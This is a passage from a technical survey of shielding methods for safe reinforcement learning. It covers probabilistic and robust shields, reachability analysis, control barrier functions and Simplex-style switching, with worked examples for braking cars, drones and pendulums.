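If a gust hits the cart with a 10% chance at each step and the horizon is at least three steps, four of the seven dangerous states still lead to a certain crash. At speed 2 with one free cell, the minimal risk of a crash is 10%. At speed 3, it is 19% with three free cells and 1% with four, because a crash then requires two gusts in a row.

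With a threshold of 5%, the cart may now hold speed 3 with seven free cells, which the adversarial shield forbids. The risk of doing so is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2.8%. But one time in ten, the gust leaves the cart at speed 3 with three free cells, where even braking carries a 19% risk, so no action meets the threshold.

The designer therefore has to choose a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits every action whose risk is within a small margin of the safest action's. A probabilistic shield can need a fallback even with a perfect model, whereas an adversarial shield never needs one if the model is right and the plant starts in the winning region.

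In the second drone demonstration, the danger was wind near buildings. In every cell, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in a fixed direction. Könighofer and colleagues computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

The lower the threshold, the fewer violations occurred. Reward did not follow the same order. The policies with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded policy and the one with threshold 0. They still flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded policy, which took the shortest and narrowest route. With threshold 0, the drone had to go all the way round. (Both demonstrations took place in simulated grids that matched the shield's model, so they are no test of a shield whose model is wrong.)

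### Permission at each step and risk in total

With a threshold of 5% at every step, the risk of the whole flight can still exceed 5%. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a policy chooses action A or action B at each of four steps, and the chance of disaster over all four should not exceed 10%. A carries no risk and B carries a risk of 8%. At the first step the shield permits B, because the policy could use A from then on and keep the total at 8%. If nothing goes wrong, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step and permits B again. A policy that uses B four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%.

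One remedy is to forbid B altogether, but on other plants a rule this strict can block every action even though a safe policy exists. Another is to remember past risks and permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues regard this as conservative and hard to compute, and they note that it restricts the policy because of past risks that did no harm. They prefer the step-by-step shield and accept the gap. That can be a reasonable choice, but the threshold is then a setting to tune, and it is a mistake to report it as the risk of the mission.

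Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave alone every policy that is already safe. If the permitted risk is zero, the classical shield from the safety game does both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, construct a five-state model and prove that no shield of the usual kind can do both in it.

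The proof uses a coin toss that sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. Suppose the robot is in the left room and the policy chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the other safe policy. The correct decision therefore depends on what the policy would have done in the right room.

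Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk taken so far and assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. In the example with A and B, it would block the second use of B because the total would reach 15.4%. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the two rooms it permits both fatal actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it has not observed. It is always safe, but in the experiments it permitted no more than the classical shield.

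What they call saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In the two rooms, one such shield permits the fatal action on the left and another permits it on the right. Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield gradually, starting from the classical shield. They go through choices that the policy has made, either in old logs or in earlier episodes, and permit a choice if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits stays within the limit. They have to wait until an episode ends to update the shield, because updating it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through.

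The table shows their results for a drone policy trained for reward alone, with a 20% limit on the probability of a crash. The model has 1,859 states.

| Shield | Crash probability | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Classical, no risk permitted | 0% | 21% |
| Step by step, blocks actions that add too much risk | 24.0% | all |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 54% |
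| Built from logs, ignores the past | 5.4% | 24% |

The step-by-step shield had no effect here, while the shield built from logs used all of the permitted risk. The advantage depends on the policy. When actions were chosen at random in the same model, the two shields with memory permitted no more than the classical one, presumably because a random policy seldom repeats a path that the shield has already cleared. The new shields are also slower and use more memory, though most controllers could tolerate the difference. On this model, the shield built during operation answered about 700 queries a second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and added 432 megabytes of memory, compared with 1.7.

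*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach by requiring the policy to output a risk budget for each possible next state along with its action. The shield accepts this output if the expected next budget, counting a forbidden state as 100%, is no larger than the current one.

With actions A and B, the policy starts with a budget of 10%. B's 8% chance of disaster is deducted from that budget, which leaves at most 2.2% for the next state, too little for a second B. After A, the whole 10% carries over. In the two rooms, the policy has to divide its 50% before the coin falls, so it cannot claim the full allowance in both rooms. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that passes this check is safe. Under further conditions, every safe policy also has a counterpart that passes and earns nearly the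 same reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. The learner now has to choose budgets as well as actions, and in the experiments a heuristic chose the budgets.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations start from transition probabilities, which an engineer usually has to estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability with a confidence interval and assume the worst value inside it. A shield is called robust if it is safe for every model whose probabilities lie within these intervals. In their experiments, they sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator, and set the intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contained the true probabilities.

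Sampling cannot show that an event is impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 100 samples, its probability could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence for a single interval. After 20,000 samples, this upper bound is still about 0.02%. The user therefore has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

The researchers tested the shields on three simulated tasks, each in two versions. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required limit. With more samples, the robust shields met the limit throughout, and their reward approached that of a shield given the true probabilities. Shields that treated the estimates as exact earned good rewards but often missed the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to measure a small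 risk, so the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof.

Sampling every action in every state includes the fatal ones, so the method can't be used for a real machine without a trustworthy simulator. Brorholt and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities while the policy trains. They assume the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In the standard setting, a program updates the estimates every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield with a threshold of 5% and a horizon of 100 steps.

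A shield built from little data can block so many actions that the policy never collects the data that would relax the shield. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent take a random action with 5% probability at each step, even if the shield forbids it. Without these random actions, the policy tended to stay on the first acceptable route it found. However, a 100-step episode includes about five random, unshielded actions, so the method offers no safety guarantee during training.

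They repeated each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In most environments, violations were about as rare as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, however, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, well above the 5% threshold. The shield relied mostly on its fallback in this task because the randomly moving second aircraft took more data to learn. A pessimistic estimate can even do harm here, because familiar routes have narrower intervals and so look safer. The shield then keeps the policy on a mediocre route when a better one may exist.

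More frequent updates had no consistent effect. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task, but lowered it from 8.2% to zero in a task where gravity pulled the plant towards a well.

The horizon mattered more, because a shield with a horizon much shorter than the mission can miss the risk it is meant to limit. In one environment, the policy chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road was also the more dangerous. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the policy took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the other road and no episodes were unsafe. In the gravity task, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

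### Incomplete observation and longer actions

A lookup table is useful only if the shield can identify the plant's current state. If a sensor reading fits several states, a conservative shield permits only the actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the cart's sensor cannot distinguish eight free cells from nine. At speed 2, accelerating is safe only with nine, so the shield has to forbid it in both cases.

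Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies under partial observation is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Conservative shields, which permit only some of the safe actions, are still possible for non-trivial examples. But they cannot correct a wrong reading, so if a vision system mistakes a wall for open space, the shield looks up the wrong state.

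Some policies choose whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive to the next junction", instead of single actions. A shield that checks only the first step may approve a manoeuvre that ends badly, but working out the risk of the whole manoeuvre normally takes a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn that risk from experience. Hand-written rules give the probability that each step is safe. A safety critic, a network that estimates safety instead of reward, learns to predict the product of these probabilities over the manoeuvre. The method then multiplies the policy's preference for each option by that option's estimated safety, so a risky option becomes less likely but may remain possible.

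The researchers tested the method in a simulated town with pedestrians and a military zone, using four options that each drove to the next junction in one direction. On the larger map, averaged over ten runs, a critic trained alongside the policy reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded policy using the same options, and by 83% compared with a policy trained by constrained reinforcement learning. A critic trained beforehand reduced violations to nearly zero. However, the critic is an estimate with no proven error bound, and the researchers assumed that the rules and sensor readings were correct. Despite its name, the method is closer to the learned Blocker of 2017 than to a shield derived from a model.

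### Tools and the limits of scale

Until recently, users who wanted a shield had to write the model in a specialist language and connect the shield to the learning program by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives this as a main reason why few people use shields. It presents TempestPy, a Python library that takes a model in the PRISM language, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and wraps the shield around a Gymnasium environment. The wrapper either gives the learner a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action the learner has chosen. If no action qualifies, the list contains the least risky ones.

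Users still have to write a model of their own plant and a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer built MiniGridSafe to provide examples. It is a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents, and it generates the PRISM models automatically. In one grid world, the policy crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations to a small number over five runs, whereas the unshielded policy learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another, an opponent patrols the grid. The shielded policy learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded policy never learned to avoid it effectively.

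TempestPy lists every state of the model explicitly, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues mention shielding methods that work in environments with billions of states. This is probably possible because most of those states differ only in features that the shield can ignore. The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states.

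A finite model of a physical machine can easily exceed billions of states. The pendulum has two state variables, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 states, which is easy to handle. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each into only ten intervals already gives a trillion states, and that would still be far too coarse for most purposes.

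## Shielding machines with continuous motion

A car has infinitely many states, and it keeps moving between decisions. A shield for it still needs an invariant set, but no table can list all the members. Sometimes a formula describes the whole set, and an engineer can prove the formula correct. Otherwise a program has to compute the set numerically or check each proposed action while the machine runs.

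### A proved rule for a braking car

Suppose a car at position x drives at speed v towards a wall at position e. Every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. Accelerating for one more cycle is safe if the car can still stop in time afterwards. During the cycle it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. Stopping from a speed w takes a distance of w²/2B. The car may therefore accelerate only if

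vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e − x.

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for one control cycle of 0.1 seconds, it covers 2.0 m and then needs 40.8 m to stop when braking at 5 m/s². It therefore needs about 42.8 m of free road to accelerate safely, but only 40 m if it brakes at once. When the free road is between these two distances, the car is still safe but has to brake. Lengthening the control cycle to one second raises the distance needed to accelerate safely to 69.4 m.

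The proof uses the quantity x + v²/2B, which is the point where the car would stop if it braked now. Braking doesn't move this point. Accelerating moves it forward, but the rule forbids accelerating if the point would pass the wall by the end of the cycle. The stopping point therefore never passes the wall, and since the car is never beyond its stopping point, the car doesn't either. This means the states with x + v²/2B ≤ e form an invariant set.

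Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for arguments of this kind. In it, an engineer can write the controller's permitted choices and the plant's differential equations as one program that repeats any number of times, and can state that every run stays safe. The engineer usually supplies the invariant, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks each step of the proof. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rule, so a learner can search for the fastest or most comfortable one.

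### Checking the action and checking the model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses such proofs to protect a learner. A tool called ModelPlex derives two run-time checks from the verified model, with a proof that each is correct.

The controller monitor takes the current state and the proposed action, and passes the action only if the verified controller could have chosen it. For the car, this means evaluating the inequality above. The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the state that followed, and tests whether the equations of motion could have produced that change. If the car accelerated at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it should now be 0.2 m/s faster. If it gained only half of that, the model has left something out, such as a slope or a slipping tyre. (The example monitor in the paper requires exact equality, which no noisy sensor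 would satisfy, so a model for a real machine has to include tolerances.)

As long as the last movement fitted the model, the learner must choose among the actions that pass the controller monitor. After a mismatch, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner visits is safe if the model is accurate. Lifting all restrictions just after something unexpected has happened is harder to justify on a dangerous machine. An engineer could instead switch to a fallback controller, which the next section covers.

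They tested the method on a simulated car that followed another one. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The policy trained without monitors crashed from 10,492 of them. The monitored policy never crashed, but it followed the leader steadily from only 473 starts, compared with 72 for the other policy. From the remaining 12,375 it braked too much and lost the leader, which still counts as safe under the proof. By the paper's counts, this happened over five times as often with monitors as without them, although its text reports fewer such cases with monitors.

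In a second test, a fault that the model did not include shifted the distance between the cars by two units with 5% probability. The monitored policy then crashed from 5 starts and the ordinary one from 10,561. The theorem doesn't apply here, so this is only experimental evidence that the shield can remain effective despite small model errors.

### Proofs that tighten as the plant runs

The braking rule needs a value for B. An engineer who is unsure of the brakes has to assume the worst case, so the vehicle drives very slowly. Feng and colleagues instead leave quantities like B as symbols in the proof, and the shield fills in bounds on them as measurements arrive.

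In one of their examples, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₁, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₁, which replaces B in the formula for stopping distance. With B = 5, θ₁ = 0.8 and φ₁ = 0.5, the guaranteed braking rate is 3.5 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs 57 m to stop. If measurements later raise θ₁ to 0.95 and lower φ₁ to 0.1, the distance falls to 43 m. The engineer proves the theorem once for all values of the bounds. The method also requires that tighter bounds can only enlarge the invariant set, so safe states remain safe as the bounds tighten.

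Sensor noise can make a bound wrong. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, adding a margin of zσ/√n to the average of n independent readings gives an upper bound on the true value that fails with probability ε, where z depends on ε. For ε of one in a million, z is about 4.75. If σ is 0.5 m/s², a single reading needs a margin of 2.4 m/s², while the average of 100 readings needs only 0.24 m/s².

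Each new bound takes its ε from a fixed safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe forever with a probability of at least one minus the budget. The guarantee is probabilistic, but the proof about the mechanics is as strict as before. If each training episode gets a fresh budget, the risks add up. For example, 4,000 episodes at one in ten million each come to 0.04%.

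A learned "inference policy" decides when to use the budget and which readings to average. It can be given where readings are available but not their values, because it could otherwise pick the most favorable ones and make the bound too optimistic. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a reading in a later control cycle.

The unknown may also vary from place to place, like the slope of a railway line. If the slope's pull changes by at most k per metre, a bound on the pull at one point gives a bound at any other point, looser by k times the distance between them. The shield therefore needs fresh readings as the train moves.

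The researchers compared three learners on four simulated problems, one of them in two versions. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
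| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. The fixed shield was useless in the bridge task because it could not learn where the bridge was. The adaptive shield recovered most of the lost return in every task, and its learner learned on its own that it had to walk along the river with its lamp on.

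Shielding took less than 15% of training time, even in unoptimised Python. On the hill it added 2.4 milliseconds per step, nearly all of it for computing the bounds. Of the 32 statements to prove across all the tasks, KeYmaera X proved 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Writing the model takes a skill that few control engineers have. If the model has the wrong form, for instance because it treats θ as constant when the brakes fade as they heat up, more readings will only tighten the shield's bounds around a wrong value.

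### Computing where the plant can go

For most machines, nobody can write down the invariant set as a formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it numerically, before the machine runs. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest forbidden state, counted as negative inside the forbidden region. Let V(x) be the smallest value that l takes from now on if the controller does its best to keep it large and the disturbance does its worst. The plant can stay safe from every state where V is positive. To find V, a program starts with V = l on a grid of points and repeats the update

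V(x) ← min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x⁺) )

until nothing changes. Here u is the action, d the disturbance and x⁺ the state a short time later. As the time step shrinks, the update turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The calculation is the safety game from the previous section, except that it gives every state a margin instead of a verdict.

For the braking car, l is e − x and V is e − x − v²/2B, the gap between the stopping point and the wall. This is the engineer's invariant, computed without using the idea behind it. At run time, the policy can act freely while V is well above zero, and the shield takes over with the maximising action when V gets close to zero. This guarantees safety for disturbances within the assumed bounds, provided the grid is fine enough for its numerical errors to be harmless.

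The grid also limits the method, because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as a finite model's does. Feng and colleagues criticise Hamilton-Jacobi methods for this poor scaling. If the robot picks up a heavier load, the program has to recompute the whole table.

Set-based reachability avoids the grid by analyzing only the current situation. It starts from a set that contains the true state, allowing for sensor error, and moves the whole set forward under the proposed action and every possible disturbance. After each step, it encloses the result in a simple shape that may be larger than the result but contains all of it. In the test Krasowski and colleagues describe, all these sets must avoid the forbidden states, and the last one must lie in a region already known to be safe, unless the episode ends there.

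Suppose the car's position is uncertain by 0.2 m, its speed by 0.1 m/s, and its acceleration and braking by 0.3 m/s² each. In the worst case, the car starts further ahead, travels faster, accelerates harder and brakes more weakly than measured. One more cycle of acceleration then requires 46.2 m of free road instead of 42.8 m.

When the equations of motion are linear, moving a set of states forward in time means multiplying matrices. Computing time grows as a power of the number of variables rather than exponentially, so this method may handle a twelve-variable robot arm that no grid could cover. Real arms aren't linear, however, and the simple shapes lose precision. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If that box turns by another 45 degrees, its enclosure is twice as wide as the original square. The square itself has then turned through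 90 degrees and would fit its old outline exactly. These errors build up with every step until the enclosure touches a forbidden state that the plant could never reach, and the shield blocks a harmless action.

It will not approve a dangerous action as long as the model covers everything the plant can do. But Feng and colleagues point out that checks at run time mostly guarantee safety only over a limited horizon, and that they give up precision or generality to be fast enough. A safe end region removes the first limit, though somebody has to compute that region. Krasowski and colleagues did so in advance for a pendulum and a flat model of a quadrotor, so at run time the shield only had to test whether the states reachable in the next step lay inside an invariant set. Every shield in their experiments kept the plant safe. (Predictive safety filters, which plan the safe continuation with model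 predictive control, come later.)

### Cutting the state space into cells

A finite shield can still protect a continuous plant if a program first divides the state space into cells and then solves the safety game on them. The cells have to suit the plant's motion. At a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the braking car loses 0.5 m/s per cycle. If each cell spans 1 m/s, the car can brake and stay in the same cell. The opponent in the game can choose this outcome every time, so in the game the car can brake forever without slowing down, and every moving state counts as dangerous.

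Velocity cells 0.5 m/s wide solve that problem, but the size of the position cells also matters. A car travelling at 20 to 20.5 m/s needs at most 42 m to stop. With position cells 1 m long, the game gives a stopping distance of 63 m, because the opponent may place the car at the far end of its cell in each of the 41 braking cycles. Shortening the cells to 0.1 m reduces this distance to 44.1 m but multiplies the number of cells by ten.

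Building a shield also requires knowing which cells the plant can reach from each cell. This can be impossible to compute exactly for plants that mix smooth motion with sudden jumps, so *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses sampling instead. In its main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. The ball loses a random part of its speed at each bounce, and a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 m up. A learned policy was not safe even with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing. To build a shield, the method takes evenly spaced states in each cell (16 in the paper's illustration), simulates each for one control period and records the cells where the ball ends up.

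This works with any simulator, however complicated. But the game will leave out any dangerous transition that starts between two sample points or depends on a rare random outcome. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give hard guarantees, and they support the shields with statistical tests of the finished controllers.

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) try to prove safety from recorded data alone. They assume that the probability of any outcome at the next step is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. They estimate the weights from the data, with confidence limits, and use a grid of points to find states from which the plant can stay safe for N steps with high probability. A limit on how fast the features change lets them extend the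 result to states between the grid points.

The proof holds for a set chosen in advance and requires independent data for each of the N steps. It does not cover a working shield, which would search for the best set and repeatedly update it from the same growing store of data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call their online version a practical template. Besides data, this version needs a safe region to start from.

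### A small program that guards the network

A neural network is hard to verify, but it can work alongside a simple controller that is easy to verify. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) train the network first and then build the simple controller.

1. A search program looks for a short formula that imitates the network while avoiding unsafe states. For one pendulum it found u = −12.05θ − 5.87ω.
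2. A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases while the formula is in control. If E exists, the states with E ≤ 0 form an invariant set.
3. If the solver fails, the program halves the range of starting states and tries again. It adds further formulas until their invariant sets cover all the starting states.
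4. At run time, the network chooses the action. If the model predicts that this action would lead out of the invariant set, the formula chooses instead.

The formula can be a poor controller, because it only has to keep the plant inside the set. The network still chooses nearly all the actions. In the pendulum test, the rod started within 20 degrees of upright. With a limit of 90 degrees, the shield never had to act. The researchers then tightened the limits to 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second, as for a personal transporter, and kept the same network. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the unshielded network broke the new limits 41 times. The shielded network never broke them, and the shield replaced only 414 of 5 million actions, or about one in 12,000. Zhu and colleagues reported that shielding added a few percent or less to the running time across a range of simulated plants.

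So a new safety limit may require only a new formula and a new polynomial, which in their experience are much easier to obtain than a newly trained network. But the proof applies only to the model given to the solver. For the pendulum, this model replaces the sine of the angle with a polynomial and assumes the rate of change stays constant during each time step. The method can include bounded disturbances, but the bounds must be wide enough to also cover the errors from these simplifications. The solver can also fail when a safe formula exists, because it searches only polynomials up to a degree that the user sets.

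### Control barrier functions

Zhu and colleagues' shield leaves the network alone until its action would leave the safe set, and then discards the action completely. A control barrier function gives a gentler correction. Let h(x) be a measure of the remaining margin, positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. (Some publications, including the review by Kushwaha and Biron, use the opposite sign.) The plant stays safe if h cannot fall any further once it reaches zero. The usual method imposes a limit on its fall everywhere:

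dh/dt ≥ −αh, with a positive constant α.

The smaller the margin h, the more slowly the condition allows it to shrink. The condition implies that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero if h(0) is positive.

For many machines, the equation of motion has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. By the chain rule, dh/dt is then ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, and the condition is a linear inequality in u. The shield looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal uₚ that satisfies it:

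minimise |u − uₚ|² subject to ∇h·f + ∇h·g u + αh ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves very quickly. If there is only one inequality and no other limit on the action, the solution takes one line of arithmetic.

Suppose a plant with dx/dt = u must stay below x = 1, and α = 2. The margin is h = 1 − x, so dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, so the shield reduces a proposed u = 1 to 0.2. At x = 0.5 the limit is 1, so the same proposal passes unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting u = 1, the plant slows as it approaches the boundary and never reaches it.

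The condition does not account for a digital controller holding each action for a whole cycle. In this example, cycles of up to half a second are harmless, but with a cycle of 0.6 seconds, the corrected action would carry the plant from 0.9 to 1.02.

The shield needs an extra margin to handle disturbances. If a push of up to 0.3 adds to u, the filter above lets the plant drift as far as x = 1.15. To prevent this, the shield has to subtract the worst push from its limit, which gives u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.3. At x = 0.9 the plant must now back away at a speed of at least 0.1, and when there is no push it can get no closer than x = 0.85. This keeps the hard guarantee, but the policy can no longer use part of the safe region.

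### Why barriers are hard to find

For the car, the distance e − x looks like a natural margin, but its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The inequality would ask for a lower speed at once, and no pedal can deliver that. The barrier has to take the brakes into account, as h = e − x − v²/2B does. With this h, the condition becomes

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1),

where a is the acceleration. When the margin is gone, it demands full braking and nothing more, so the brakes can always comply. The constant α decides how early the shield steps in. At 20 m/s with 42.8 m of free road, α = 2 already requires braking at 3.6 m/s², whereas α = 10 permits an acceleration of 2 m/s², just as the proved rule does for a cycle of 0.1 seconds.

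The guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than the barrier was designed for. Suppose a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s². A car moving at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, has h = 0, so the condition requires braking at 5 m/s² and the program has no solution within the real limits. Even braking as hard as it can, the car hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. Engineers often let the software relax the inequality when it has no solution, which keeps the controller running but without a proof of safety.

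To confirm that a function is a barrier, the engineer must show that at every state in the safe region, some available action satisfies the inequality. High-school mechanics is enough for one car on a straight road, but no general method exists for a legged robot or an arm working among people. The other methods can sometimes supply a barrier. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation yields a suitable margin for plants with few variables, and the polynomial of Zhu and colleagues serves as a barrier for one particular controller. Whichever source the engineer uses, finding the invariant set is much harder than solving the quadratic program.

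A barrier also depends on the equation of motion, which a learner may not know exactly. An early attempt to handle this in reinforcement learning was *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019). Feng and colleagues list it among the methods that represent the unknown part of the motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function and how uncertain each prediction is. They object that the resulting guarantee depends on prior assumptions about the function, which are nearly impossible to check by experiment.

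Their own train shield from 2025 addresses the same problem with explicit bounds. Its invariant is effectively a barrier, with a braking rate that improves as readings come in. On the varying tracks it achieved a return of 9.1 without a crash, compared with 5.8 for the fixed version. It too needs an assumption about the unknown function, a limit k on how fast the slope can change, but a railway engineer can at least compare k with a survey of the line.

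## Joining a learned policy to a stabilising controller

Most machines that might benefit from a learned policy already run under an older controller. It is often a PID controller, which computes its action from the present error, the error's running total and its rate of change. Another common choice is the linear-quadratic regulator, which is optimal for a linear model with a quadratic cost. Such a controller may be slow or wasteful, but engineers know that it stabilises the plant and often know from which states. That knowledge removes much of the search for an invariant set. An engineer can switch between the old controller and the policy, add their actions together, or restrict learning to policies that keep the plant stable.

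### The Simplex switch

Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s, is the classic way to switch between controllers. An unverified advanced controller runs the plant until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and then a certified backup takes over, as described in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026).

The switching condition often uses the fallback controller's Lyapunov function V. The engineer picks a level c so that the region V ≤ c contains no forbidden state and the fallback never needs more force there than the motor can supply. The fallback keeps the plant inside this region, so the policy may act for another cycle only if the plant is certain to stay there until the cycle ends.

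For the pendulum, the fallback can be the earlier hand-written policy u = −10 sin θ − ω, with its energy V = ½ω² + 15(1 − cos θ). In the region V ≤ 0.25, it needs at most 1.96 of the available 2 newton metres, and no torque the motor can produce there raises V faster than 5.4 per second. With 100 decisions per second, V can rise by at most 0.054 per cycle, so the learned policy may keep control while V is below about 0.19. With 20 decisions per second, V could rise by 0.27, which exceeds the region's limit of 0.25, so the learned policy could never be given control. A monitor that evaluates the proposed torque instead of the worst possible one is less strict, but it must predict the plant's motion more accurately.

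This switch lets the policy improve the balancing but never the swing-up, because the hanging rod is far outside the region. To protect the swing-up too, the engineer would need a fallback that works much further from upright.

Simplex also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy regains control only when V has fallen to 0.1, the two controllers don't alternate at every cycle. But they may go on forever with the policy pushing V up to 0.19 and the fallback bringing it back down. The rod then stays within the region, so it is safe, but it never settles upright.

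### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Switching can do worse than prevent settling. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (x, y). Controller A moves it to (2y, 0) and controller B moves it to (0, 2x), which correspond to the matrices

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Either controller alone brings every state to zero in two steps. If they alternate from (1, 0), starting with B, the state goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), growing fourfold every two steps.

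Each controller has a Lyapunov function, x² + 5y² for A and 5x² + y² for B. Controller B takes the first step, which lowers its own function from 5 to 4 but raises A's from 1 to 20. Controller A takes the next step, which lowers its own function from 20 to 16 but raises B's from 4 to 80. A monitor that checks only the active controller's function would record a decrease at every step while the plant's state diverges.

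One remedy is to find a single function that decreases under both controllers. Another is to require a minimum time between switches, which would be two steps here. The designer can also limit the total number of switches, so that eventually only the fallback controls the plant.

### CALF, step by step

*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) takes the last of these routes. Its method learns while the plant runs, without a model, and assumes a fallback controller that brings the plant to a goal set from every state. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s. The designer chooses a required drop ν in the critic's value and two constants, C_low and C_up, that limit that value.

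1. Choose critic weights whose value at the starting state s lies between C_low|s|² and C_up|s|². Let the fallback choose the first action. Store the weights, the state and the action as a reference.
2. Apply the chosen action and observe the new state.
3. Find the action with the lowest predicted cost according to the stored critic.
4. Try to refit the critic to the recorded costs under two conditions. Its value at the new state must be at least ν below the stored reference value, and it must lie between the two limits for that state.
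5. If such weights exist, store them with the new state and action, and send the learned action to the plant.
6. If none exist, keep the stored critic and reference frozen, and send the fallback's action instead. Then return to step 2.

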